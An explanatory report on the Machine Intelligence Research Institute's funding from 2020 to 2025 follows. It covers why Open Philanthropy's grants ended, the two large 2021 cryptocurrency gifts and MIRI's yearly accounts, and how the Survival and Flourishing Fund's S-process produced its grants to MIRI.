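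The largest gift came with limits on how fast MIRI could spend it. If MIRI used its full allowance for 2021, it had to leave about $10.6 million of the gift alone until 2023 or later. The other $19.4 million of its $30 million would still have covered more than three years' spending. If Open Philanthropy had repeated its $7.7 million grant at the start of 2022, MIRI would have had nearly $38 million, or more than six years' spending.

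Open Philanthropy listed "room for more funding" among the subjects its committee discussed before voting on MIRI's grants. The term means how much more money an organisation could put to good use, given what it already has or expects. By this standard MIRI had a much weaker claim in 2022 than in 2020, whatever anyone thought of its research. In 2021 MIRI told supporters that its reserves were strong and that it wouldn't run a fundraiser. It held no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025.

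Because MIRI was wealthy, a funder whose opinion of it hadn't changed had a good reason to wait before making another grant. But Open Philanthropy might not have renewed the grant even if MIRI had been poor.

That reason weakened with time. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million. If its funds fell steadily from $30 million over those four years, they would have dropped below two years' spending around the start of 2025. MIRI would then have been short of money by its own standard, but Open Philanthropy still recommended no grants for its general work.

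### Did Open Philanthropy give up on the research?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's conditions for continued support included either a case for MIRI's research that was easier to check or some new achievement. MIRI then made its work harder to check. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first research organisation in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings. MIRI feared that open publication would help others build a superintelligent machine that nobody could control.

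Secrecy alone can't explain why the grants ended, because Open Philanthropy made its two largest annual commitments to MIRI after the move to secrecy, when it still had its earlier doubts.

In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research directions it had launched in 2017 had been a disappointment and that it was winding them down, and most of its engineers left. Eight months earlier, MIRI had written that its new grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team.

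In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee described a research push in 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project, involving many people, to develop a speculative idea. The employee called it "absolutely the right bet" but said it produced essentially nothing. A funder who backs long shots can accept a result like that, but it isn't one of the things Open Philanthropy had said would justify further renewals.

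MIRI's mathematicians were more successful. In a 2021 paper, Scott Garrabrant introduced a new way to work out which of several variables came first in time, without starting from a diagram of what causes what. One regular reviewer of AI safety research thought the paper was excellent. But this was again abstract work on the foundations of reasoning, and good results would not have settled the advisers' earlier doubts about the relevance of such work.

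MIRI announced its setback a year before the grant ran out, so the timing fits the idea that Open Philanthropy gave up on the research. But there is no sign that Open Philanthropy's staff drew this conclusion. They had supported MIRI since 2016 while doubting most of its research, so continued doubt can't be the whole explanation.

The setback also reduced the amount of money MIRI needed. MIRI had fewer people to pay, and it planned to spend about $1.5 million less in 2022 than it had in 2020. At the start of 2022, a funder would have concluded that MIRI could use little more money, even if their opinion of agent foundations had stayed the same. The failure of the research and the gifts of 2021 were both reasons for a funder to give less, and nothing in the public record separates their effects.

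### New decision-makers and a shortage of money

Open Philanthropy was also changing how it made these decisions. In February 2022, two years after awarding MIRI its last grant, it closed its committee. It had created the committee so that no single programme officer would have to recommend these grants, and averaging the votes had favoured organisations that divided opinion. The committee's work passed to two teams, one for building the field of global catastrophic risks and one for effective altruism in global health and wellbeing.

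Large grants for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy came to depend on one person, Ajeya Cotra, who started making grants in November 2022. She spent her first few months mainly on academics and other applicants who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founders had been major donors to the field. In 2023 she still had no team and described herself as the only person there working primarily on funding technical research. She spent much of her time renewing existing commitments, but MIRI's grant had run out by then. To get a new research grant, MIRI would probably have had to persuade her when she was already short of time.

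Money was also tight outside Open Philanthropy. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for the kinds of projects it supported. This smaller fund had given MIRI $100,000 in 2020. Its applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to about 90 a month in early 2023.

None of this was specific to MIRI, but it makes it easier to see how 2022 and 2023 could have passed without anyone at Open Philanthropy deciding against MIRI. An Open Philanthropy grant-maker warned around this time that people shouldn't conclude that a project was poor value merely because the organization hadn't funded it.

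### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking overall and less than 10% in any one field. It stressed that it had made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures had expanded too quickly, and its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they found more convincing and had time to understand.

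Good Ventures did not list the areas. People who followed its grants named the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Some of the other areas concerned AI.

Moskovitz explained more fully in the public discussion that followed. He said that every area he supported took some of his energy, and that areas he found unconvincing took more. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time but had not yet been persuaded to fund it. When a critic suggested that he was especially worried about anything that might harm his reputation or seem weird, he first replied that this was basically right, though he thought the harm affected the whole effective altruism movement. He later withdrew the reply, saying that readers had all misunderstood it.

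The announcement can't be why Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI ended, because it came about two and a half years after the period covered by the last grant. Moskovitz might have objected to MIRI privately before then, but this is less likely to have decided the matter, because he wrote that he had "deferred for a really long time" before the strain became too much. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, has said that Good Ventures used to approve practically every grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. If both are right, Good Ventures would probably have approved a recommendation to fund MIRI in 2022, so either Open Philanthropy's staff didn't make one or MIRI didn't want a grant.

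The withdrawal may still help explain the lack of grants in 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. MIRI had just turned to public campaigning, and its donors could expect to answer questions about that work.

In October 2025, Good Ventures relaxed its position and became willing to consider work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, partly because it was working with more donors by then. The update did not mention MIRI, and none of the areas it named obviously covered MIRI's work.

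### Habryka's argument about reputation

Habryka made the most direct public claim about MIRI later in 2024, when he wrote that it "could not get OP funding". He listed many others in the same position, including Lightcone and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He couldn't think of anyone he would credit with creating or shaping the field of AI safety who could still get Open Philanthropy's support, although he later allowed for an exception or two. He meant that they couldn't get funding for the work they considered most important.

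Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had come to avoid people who might say something strange or controversial, or who might annoy its allies or Moskovitz's. He thought it could never state this rule, because doing so would itself cause a scandal. Instead, people who didn't take the hint would get less and less money, or none.

Habryka warned at the start that he was speculating about people who had reasons to hide what they were doing. He was confident of the broad trends but thought he was more likely than usual to be wrong about details. He did not describe any MIRI application that Open Philanthropy had turned down.

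His theory is hard to test because it predicts Open Philanthropy's silence about its reasons. But Open Philanthropy would probably also have kept quiet if it thought MIRI had enough money, since funders seldom explain the grants they don't make, so its silence is little help in choosing between the two explanations.

Habryka had his own grievance against Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 had refused to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. That is a reason to treat his account with caution, but he had also seen firsthand how Open Philanthropy ends its support. He said he waited six months, expecting to send more details of his plans, before the staff told him without warning that they weren't interested. He said they had never asked how much money he wanted.

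Open Philanthropy later confirmed part of what Habryka wrote. He had claimed that it wouldn't fund any policy work even slightly right of centre, because of Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, replied that Good Ventures had said it was the wrong funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but that the boundary was fuzzy and pretty far from where Habryka had drawn it. Habryka had noticed a real restriction but exaggerated its extent, and he may have done the same with MIRI.

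Timing also limits how much Habryka's account can explain. When someone objected that Open Philanthropy had supported people on his list, he answered that it had funded almost all of them in 2022, directly or indirectly, but that this was no evidence about the present. He was therefore describing a change that mostly came after 2022, when MIRI's last grant had already run out.

Habryka also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had funded AI Impacts fairly recently, so a connection with MIRI evidently did not rule a project out.

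Another participant in the discussion suggested a more mundane explanation. Open Philanthropy had only two people making grants for technical AI safety, and perhaps it wasn't a very big funder of such work. Habryka agreed that its technical grantmaking had been limited, but he thought it still came to around $50 million a year. If that's right, Open Philanthropy could have afforded a grant to MIRI at the 2020 level, which would have taken up about 8% of the total.

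### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser had been MIRI's executive director before Nate Soares. Late in 2024 he published a list of what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks. He did not discuss MIRI, but he wrote that a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and that most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong. Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities. Very often the staff thought the work was good but had other priorities that quarter or thought they were the wrong team to support it.

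He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures. In the previous year it had helped them give tens of millions of dollars to organisations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* says that it had begun to work with other funders on a large scale because Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, and presents this as a major change of direction.

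Habryka replied that these other donors made little practical difference. Muehlhauser had admitted that the donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Habryka conceded that the share might be much lower in AI governance but stood by his estimate for Open Philanthropy as a whole.

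The two of them then argued over a large project that other donors were funding with about $20 million a year. Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with half of this money, or $10 million. Good Ventures was paying out about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so he calculated that Open Philanthropy would need about three projects of this size before other donors' share passed 5%. The result depends heavily on the half credit, which he admitted was a rough choice. But he thought that even full credit would not bring the share above 5%, and he offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024 was over 90%.

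This disagreement affects how much anyone can learn from the lack of a grant to MIRI. If Habryka was right, an organisation that Good Ventures wouldn't support had little hope of getting much money through Open Philanthropy. If other donors mattered as much as Muehlhauser suggested, Open Philanthropy's staff could think well of MIRI and refer it to another donor. Both men agreed that people should stop using "OP is funding" as shorthand.

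Muehlhauser's warning about guesses applies to every explanation of why MIRI's grants ended, including the idea that Open Philanthropy lost faith in the research. It applies least to the suggestion that MIRI had enough money, because that depends mainly on MIRI's finances and much less on anyone's private motives.

### How much do they disagree about the danger?

At least one member of Open Philanthropy's staff, Muehlhauser, was far from thinking MIRI was badly wrong about the danger of AI. Staff who did think so would have had a simple reason not to fund its new campaign. Eliezer Yudkowsky says that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He suspects that people in effective altruism often prefer milder versions of this message because of what they can say "in polite company".

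Muehlhauser answered only for himself, saying that Open Philanthropy had no single view. His own reasoning since 2010 had led him to believe that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, "probably everyone dies (or is severely disempowered)". He was less sure when he gave weight to the opinions of others who had studied the question. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about the effects of poorly understood technologies that don't exist yet.

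Muehlhauser wanted people who share Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he considered public argument only a small part of the necessary work. He thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, for example on government AI safety institutes and export controls for advanced chips. A grant-maker who thinks this way could share most of MIRI's fears and still prefer to fund someone else, even with no worry about embarrassment.

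One critic of Open Philanthropy's policy work said that it had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. The critic assumed that Open Philanthropy thought the people behind these efforts were too inexperienced and the risk of doing harm was too high, and added that the problem had become less severe over time. MIRI's new strategy depended on speaking very plainly about these dangers, so such caution could easily have counted against MIRI.

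Reputation is the best-supported explanation for the lack of a grant in 2024 and 2025, if the word covers everything that made MIRI tiring to support. MIRI's reserves no longer explain much by 2025, and old doubts about agent foundations had little bearing on a campaign to halt AI development. But the evidence for reputation is only modest, because Good Ventures never named MIRI and a preference for quieter policy work would have had the same result. Any objection Moskovitz had wasn't permanent, since he gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026. His gift came within months of MIRI's first public fundraiser in six years, so MIRI may also not have asked for money during much of this period.

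## What paid for MIRI's work from 2021 to 2025?

Two cryptocurrency gifts in May 2021, worth about $20 million together, paid for most of MIRI's work from 2021 to 2025. They equalled roughly 61% of the approximately $32.6 million that MIRI spent over those five years. Other donors and MIRI's investments supplied the rest. MIRI started 2021 with about $9.6 million and expected to finish 2025 with about $10 million, not counting its December fundraiser, so it spent nearly everything that came in. Most of that money came in 2021, and new gifts covered only about 18% of MIRI's spending from 2022 to 2024.

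### The accounts year by year

The table gives all amounts in millions of dollars. Those up to 2024 come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the main figures from MIRI's yearly tax returns (Form 990). The 2025 amounts are estimates that MIRI published with its fundraiser.

| Year | Gifts | Investments and other income | Spending | Net assets at end of year |
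|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.63 | 1.02 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 1.09 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | –2.12 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 6.51 | 15.24 |
| 2025, before the fundraiser | 1.1 to 1.9, with investments | counted under gifts | about 7.1 | about 10 |

Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. The figure for investments and other income is the amount that makes each year's accounts balance. It consists mostly of interest, dividends and changes in the value of MIRI's stocks and bonds, including those it had not sold.

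Revenue on Form 990 can mislead because it excludes gains and losses on unsold investments. MIRI reported $1.9 million for 2022. But its investments lost so much value that year that total revenue in its audited accounts was minus $490,936, according to Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*.

MIRI's revenue reached $25.6 million in 2021, but its spending fell that year and its revenue dropped by more than 90% the next. Intellispect, a website that profiles charities from their tax returns, credits MIRI with "exceptional growth" based on the 2021 revenue, which is misleading.

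In 2024 MIRI received $595,907 from donors, less than in any other year since at least 2010. In 2010, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, it received $756,002 but spent only about a tenth of what it spent in 2024.

MIRI made about $1.45 million from its investments that year, nearly two and a half times what it received in gifts. According to MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the money came from $619,340 in interest and dividends, $274,675 in profit on investments it sold, and a $558,101 rise in the value of the investments it kept.

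### Two gifts of cryptocurrency in May 2021

The larger gift was 3,001 MKR tokens, which give their holders a say in running MakerDAO, a project on the Ethereum network that issues a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady price. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each. The total was twice Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI.

The smaller gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who unexpectedly gave MIRI 1,050 ether the day before it announced both donations. The ether was worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 per coin. Buterin had already given MIRI more than $1 million, some of it in its 2017 fundraiser.

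The MKR donor remains anonymous, and MIRI's pages give conflicting accounts of the donor's earlier gifts. The 2021 announcement describes a cryptocurrency investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. But MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the 2021 donor's earlier gift under 2018, and lists a "different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor" for 2017. MIRI may have confused two donors' records.

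The anonymous investor's gift is also missing from MIRI's list of top contributors, which includes only donors who wish to appear there. Open Philanthropy is first on that list, with $15.9 million, and Buterin is second, but *Transparency and Financials* puts the investor ahead of Open Philanthropy. If the earlier $1.01 million also came from the investor, their total is $16.6 million.

The two gifts made up more than three-quarters of the $25.8 million in donations that MIRI reported for 2021. Most of the other $5.3 million probably came from Open Philanthropy. If it paid its last general-support grant in two equal instalments, about $3.85 million arrived in 2021.

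MIRI seems to have lost a little money between receiving the tokens and selling them. On its tax returns, it treats about $20.46 million of its 2021 donations as "unusual grants", a category for exceptional gifts that a charity may leave out when it shows how broad its support is. That is about $492,000 more than the announced value of the two gifts. MIRI also reported a loss of $495,133 on assets it sold that year. The difference and the loss are nearly equal, so MIRI probably recorded the tokens at their price when they arrived and sold them after the price had fallen by 2% or 3%.

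### How the spending limit worked

The MKR donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the gift per year until 2025, when the remaining $5,592,829 became available. MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant.

MIRI's accounts separate restricted money, which carries a donor's conditions, from money it can spend freely. The table below compares the restricted money with how much of the MKR gift would have been left if MIRI had spent its full allowance every year. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

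| Year | Allowance from the gift | Allowance as a share of spending | Left of the gift at end of year | All restricted money at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.5 | 37% | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| 2022 | 2.5 | 47% | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 2.5 | 36% | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 38% | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 5.6 | 79% | 0 | – |

The restricted money fell by about $2.5 million a year, so MIRI apparently used all or nearly all of its allowance. The extra $0.7 million to $1 million presumably had other conditions attached, such as donations for projects that MIRI hosts.

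The allowance covered less than half of MIRI's spending in every year before 2025, so MIRI had to find about $15.5 million elsewhere from 2021 to 2024. It could do this easily because it held $15.6 million in unrestricted funds at the end of 2021, more than two years' spending. The donor's limit therefore need not have changed how much MIRI spent.

The limit meant that MIRI could not have used the MKR money to pay for a sudden expansion, such as doubling its staff in 2022. It also guaranteed that more than a third of the gift would remain in 2025, when MIRI had a new strategy and a book to promote.

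### Why MIRI held no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024

MIRI (2024), an update for supporters, gives several reasons why the organisation went so long without a fundraiser. Donors had been generous in 2020 and 2021, MIRI had scaled back its research while it reconsidered its strategy, and its investments did well in 2024.

The MKR and ether donations mattered most. Without them, MIRI would have run out of money around the end of 2023 if it had spent the same amounts.

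Lower spending also helped. MIRI's costs peaked in 2020, when its team was largest. If MIRI had kept spending at that rate, it would have spent $5.3 million more by the end of 2024.

In 2022, the year it spent least, MIRI saved more on offices than on people, although its account suggests that it saved money by doing less research. Its spending on premises fell from about $1.07 million in 2021, by Intellispect's figures, to $269,072 in 2022, according to Siviq. That drop accounts for more than half of the fall in total spending that year. Staff costs fell by about $510,000, though the number of employees on its tax return hardly changed, from 31 to 32.

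Investments contributed the least over the whole period. Together with minor income, they added about $2 million net from 2021 to 2024, because losses in 2022 cancelled half of the gains from the other years.

But investment gains may be why MIRI didn't hold a fundraiser in 2024. It had planned one because it expected its reserves to drop below its target of two years' spending. Most of the reserves were in American and foreign stocks and bonds, which rose, and MIRI also thought it was spending less than planned. It now expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, so it published the update without holding the fundraiser. Without its investment gains of $1.45 million, it would probably have missed the target.

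MIRI's forecast was too optimistic. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 but spent $6.5 million, according to its tax return, and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million. A better forecast might not have changed the decision, because those assets were just enough to cover the next two years. MIRI later put its spending for 2025 at $7.1 million and its likely budget for 2026 at $8 million, a total of $15.1 million.

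### How much came in during 2025?

MIRI hadn't published a breakdown of its 2025 income when it launched its fundraiser that December, but the total can be estimated from its reserves. If it began the year with the $16 million it had forecast and spent $7.1 million, it would have had $8.9 million left without new income. It expected to have $10 million, so about $1.1 million must have come from gifts and investments.

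The tax return gives a higher estimate. With net assets of $15.2 million at the start and no new income, MIRI would have had $8.1 million left, so about $1.9 million must have come in. Both estimates are approximate, because MIRI rounded its reserves to the nearest million or so, and net assets include things like office equipment that it can't easily spend.

By either estimate, new money covered only about a sixth to a quarter of MIRI's spending in 2025 before the fundraiser. Much of that money may not have come from donors, since MIRI's investments could have supplied most of it if they did as well as in 2024.

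The last $5.6 million of the MKR gift became available that year too, but it was already part of MIRI's reserves. Once MIRI had spent that much, the gift's conditions protected no money for 2026.

### Smaller donors

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, had given MIRI $788,994 by April 2026. Jed McCaleb, who developed the cryptocurrency systems Ripple and Stellar, had given $773,137. These totals cover MIRI's whole history and include matching funds.

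MIRI's older list, which dates from after May 2021, gives a rough idea of what each donor has added since.

| Donor | Older list | April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $678,994 | $788,994 | $110,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $773,137 | – |
| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | $750,000 | – |
| Edwin Evans | $564,197 | $639,196 | $74,999 |
| Richard Schwall | $473,730 | $573,730 | $100,000 |
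| Blake Borgeson | $350,492 | $510,492 | $160,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $250,252 | $412,252 | $162,000 |

The increases total about $607,000, less than a tenth of MIRI's annual spending. Some of this money may have come from the December 2025 fundraiser rather than the lean years before it. Buterin's total did not change. Evans and Borgeson sit on MIRI's board, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so several of these supporters already had ties to MIRI or its better-known donors.

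Some of the money that MIRI reported as gifts was for other people's work. Alongside MIRI's 2021 tax return, Intellispect lists eleven grants to MIRI from other nonprofits, totaling $669,612. The largest was $221,000 from Founders Pledge, intended for AI Impacts, the research group that MIRI hosts.

MIRI also granted $200,000 to the Center for AI Policy in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That was a sixth of what MIRI received from donors that year.

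MIRI reported a total of $3.4 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024, which limits how much it can have depended on Tallinn and SFF in this period. Even if they had given all of it, they would have paid for less than a fifth of what MIRI spent in those three years.

### Living on two large gifts

After the gifts of 2021, MIRI no longer needed a funder to renew its grants in order to continue. Open Philanthropy's larger grants had lasted two or three years, after which it had to decide whether to make another, while the MKR donor committed five years of funding at once.

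MIRI needed that freedom more than most organisations would have. When the gifts arrived, it was continuing its main research agenda but winding down the disappointing projects it had started in 2017. In its 2022 tax return, it wrote that its research leaders were searching for "new promising research directions" while other staff continued existing work. It described a similar search in 2023. Few funders would have offered $5 million or more a year to an organisation still looking for its next research direction, so without the gifts MIRI might have had to shrink sharply or settle on a plan sooner.

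Whether this was good for MIRI's mission depends on how good MIRI's judgement was. A funder who reviews an organisation every two years can stop it from wasting money, but can also force it to drop valuable work that is hard to explain. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had struggled to see the point of MIRI's research even when it was going well.

The dollar value of the gifts also depended heavily on luck. If the donor had given the same number of MKR tokens but they had sold for half as much, MIRI would have had $7.8 million less. With the same spending, its reserves would have fallen below two years' spending in 2023 and ended 2024 at about $7.4 million, roughly one year's spending.

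By the end of 2021, MIRI held almost all its assets in cash or publicly traded securities. These carried risks of their own, as MIRI found in 2022, but the collapse of a single cryptocurrency could no longer wipe out its budget. MIRI was still exposed to cryptocurrency prices through its donors, because those who hold their wealth in cryptocurrency can give much more in some years than in others.

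The gifts also made it harder to tell whether anyone supported what MIRI was doing, because a gift made in 2021 is poor evidence that the donor would have paid for MIRI's work three years later. MIRI announced Buterin's gift as support for its research programme, but by 2024 it was using its reserves to build up communications and policy teams. There is no sign that it broke a promise to either donor, since the announced terms of the MKR gift limited when MIRI could spend the money but not what it could spend it on.

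The fall in other gifts, from $1.6 million in 2022 to $0.6 million in 2024, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. MIRI was moving away from research in those years, and some donors may have disliked the change. But MIRI also wasn't running fundraisers and had told supporters it had plenty of money, so even donors who liked the new strategy had good reason to give elsewhere first.

At the end of 2024, MIRI said it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its research in 2019 would pay for communications and policy, and it invited donors to give or get in touch so that it could find out. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, because the case for it was simpler and more people had heard that AI could be dangerous. If funding proved harder to raise, MIRI expected to have to "drastically change" its plans. It could wait another year for the answer because it still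 had $15.2 million.

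## How much did Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give, and how was it decided?

From 2020 to 2025, SFF recommended $2,544,000 for MIRI's own work, all but $60,000 of it from Jaan Tallinn. Of Tallinn's share, $1,661,000 dates from 2021 to 2025 and equalled about 5% of MIRI's spending in those years. Even if all the money MIRI has ever credited to Tallinn, SFF and BERI had arrived in those five years, it would have covered less than a fifth of MIRI's spending.

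### Tallinn's giving

MIRI credits Tallinn personally with $1,631,447 over its whole history, about as much as it credits to the Thiel Foundation, one of its past supporters. MIRI doesn't date Tallinn's gifts, but it lists him among its recent contributors, which means only that he gave at least $500 in the five years before April 2026.

Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, publicly committed to a minimum level of giving from 2020 to 2024. The minimum for 2024 was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, or $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported that he made $51 million in grants in 2024. The pledge then ended, but he kept giving and promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. When a reader asked how he planned to give away the rest of his money before advanced AI arrives, Tallinn replied that he had no plan because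 he was quite unsure how soon that would be.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated applications in three SFF rounds, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that Tallinn created SFF largely to take decisions about his donations out of his own hands. He could then truthfully tell people that the decisions weren't his, and wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was after his money. If this worked perfectly, an organisation couldn't rely on Tallinn at all and would have to win over a new set of evaluators every time. But Tallinn still chooses the evaluators and decides how much money each of them directs.

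### How the S-process works

The "S" stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* names Tallinn and Andrew Critch among the five people who developed the method. A round now goes roughly like this:

1. An organisation applies. A separate group of people can award it a "speculation grant", which usually pays out before the round begins. An applicant that gets at least $10,000 this way is sure of a place in the round.
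2. The funders choose between four and twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders.
3. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant. The curve gives the value of one more dollar, depending on how much the applicant already has, and it slopes downwards because the most useful spending comes first.
4. The evaluators meet three or four times to compare their views, and revise their curves.
5. The funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, which settle how much money each one directs.
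6. The software gives the evaluators turns. At each turn it moves $1,000 of an evaluator's budget to whichever applicant that evaluator's curves rank highest, after counting what everyone has given so far.
7. The funders can adjust the result, and they have the final say.

Suppose two evaluators, Ann and Ben, have $80,000 each, and the applicants are a mathematics group and a policy group. Ann gives the mathematics group's first dollar 10 points, and her score for each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $100,000. She gives the policy group's first dollar 6 points, falling to zero at $300,000. Ben gives every dollar to the mathematics group zero points. He gives the policy group's first dollar 8 points, falling to zero at $200,000.

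All of Ben's money goes to the policy group. Ann's goes to the mathematics group at first, but she values that group's next dollar less with every turn. After she and Ben have each had 50 turns, she is indifferent between the two groups. She then splits her last $30,000, giving $10,000 to mathematics and $20,000 to policy.

| Turns taken by each evaluator | Mathematics group has | Policy group has | Ann's score for the next dollar: mathematics / policy |
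|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | 10 / 6 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 5 / 5 |
| 80 | $60,000 | $100,000 | 4 / 4 |

If Ann and Ben had voted on whether to fund the mathematics group, it would have received one vote out of two, short of a majority. If four more evaluators joined, each with $80,000 and the same views as Ben, the mathematics group would lose the vote five to one, yet its grant would rise to $80,000. Ben and the four new evaluators would soon bring the policy group up to $200,000, where they see no use for more. Ann would then value the policy group's next dollar at only 2 points, so her whole budget would go to mathematics.

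Open Philanthropy's committee also favoured applicants who divided opinion, but each new opponent lowered the average. In the S-process, opponents can only decline to use their own money and try to change Ann's mind. Evaluators in 2021 couldn't enter negative scores, so an applicant they considered harmful did no worse than one they considered useless.

SFF does this on purpose and says it generally favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone would like to fund. It later reduced the effect by adding a simulated evaluator with its own budget, whose curves are the average of the other evaluators'.

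### Large requests and little time

The method once rewarded applicants for asking for more. In 2021 an evaluator set three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the point where more money became useless, and the shape of the decline between them. If the mathematics group had convinced Ann that it could use $200,000, her score would have fallen half as fast. She would then have given the group all $80,000, even in the two-person example, without thinking any better of its work.

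Zvi (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes a better version in which evaluators build each curve from several straight pieces. They can now give high priority to an applicant's first $100,000 and little or none to funding beyond that.

The evaluators' limited time is a harder problem. In 2024 each had well over 100 applications to read, and about $1 million depended on their choices. Zvi read most applications once, looked at some of the links, and ruled them out if nothing stood out. He might spend 30 to 60 minutes on the phone with an applicant that interested him. He was most confident when somebody he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, and he admitted that this favoured insiders. Dewey, in contrast, had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research. An SFF grant to MIRI is therefore good evidence that at least one evaluator thought well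 of it, but not that anyone had examined its work afresh.

### SFF's grants for MIRI's own work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants shows four rounds with money for MIRI itself.

| Round | From Tallinn | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | $280,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| 2020, second half | $543,000 | – | $543,000 |
| 2021 to 2023, six rounds | – | – | – |
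| 2024 | $54,000 | – | $54,000 |
| 2025 | $1,607,000 (matching) | – | $1,607,000 |
| 2026 | – | – | – |
| Total | $2,484,000 | $60,000 | $2,544,000 |

The public list of grants may be slightly incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) explains that, in the second half of 2020, any evaluator could keep a grant off the list by refusing to endorse it. Funders could also use what they learned in a round to make grants that the process hadn't recommended.

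The two grants of 2020 equalled about 11% of MIRI's spending that year, when Open Philanthropy was still its main institutional funder. SFF then recommended nothing for MIRI's own work for three years, the period when it is usually said to have taken over from Open Philanthropy. MIRI had large reserves and may not have applied. SFF doesn't publish a list of unsuccessful applicants, so its published records don't show whether MIRI did.

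MIRI received a grant again in 2024, but it was only $54,000, enough to fund about three days of its work. Zvi, one of the twelve evaluators, said he was confident that people should support those at MIRI in doing whatever they thought best. But MIRI needed more than his whole budget, and he thought other donors could easily see the case for it, so he saved his money for applicants who would struggle to find another funder. He made a similar decision about METR, which tests advanced AI models. An applicant can therefore do badly in the S-process even when an evaluator admires it.

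### The award of 2025

A year later MIRI received the third-largest award of the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows which evaluators the award came from. Six people sat on the Main Track and three each on the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. In 2024, Freedom Track members had instructions to give extra weight to freedom, especially where AI affects it.

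| Source of the recommendation | For MIRI | For all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 | $13.99 million |
| Main Track | $46,000 | $14.97 million |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $1.8 million |
| Simulated average evaluator | $0 | $3.58 million |

The three evaluators on this track, Zvi, Nell Watson and someone who chose to remain anonymous, accounted for 97% of the award. It may have been only one or two of them, but we can't tell because SFF doesn't publish individual evaluators' figures. MIRI was a much lower priority for the other two tracks and for the simulated average, as in the example of Ann and the five sceptics. No evaluator publicly disowned the award, although SFF allowed them to and marked two other grants in the round as disowned.

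The size of MIRI's $1.6 million award from the Freedom Track also depended on Tallinn trusting the track's three evaluators with far more money than planned. SFF had expected the track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but it directed almost $14 million. If it had directed $4 million and MIRI had received the same share, MIRI would have got about $450,000. This comparison is rough, because evaluators with less money would first cut the grants they cared least about.

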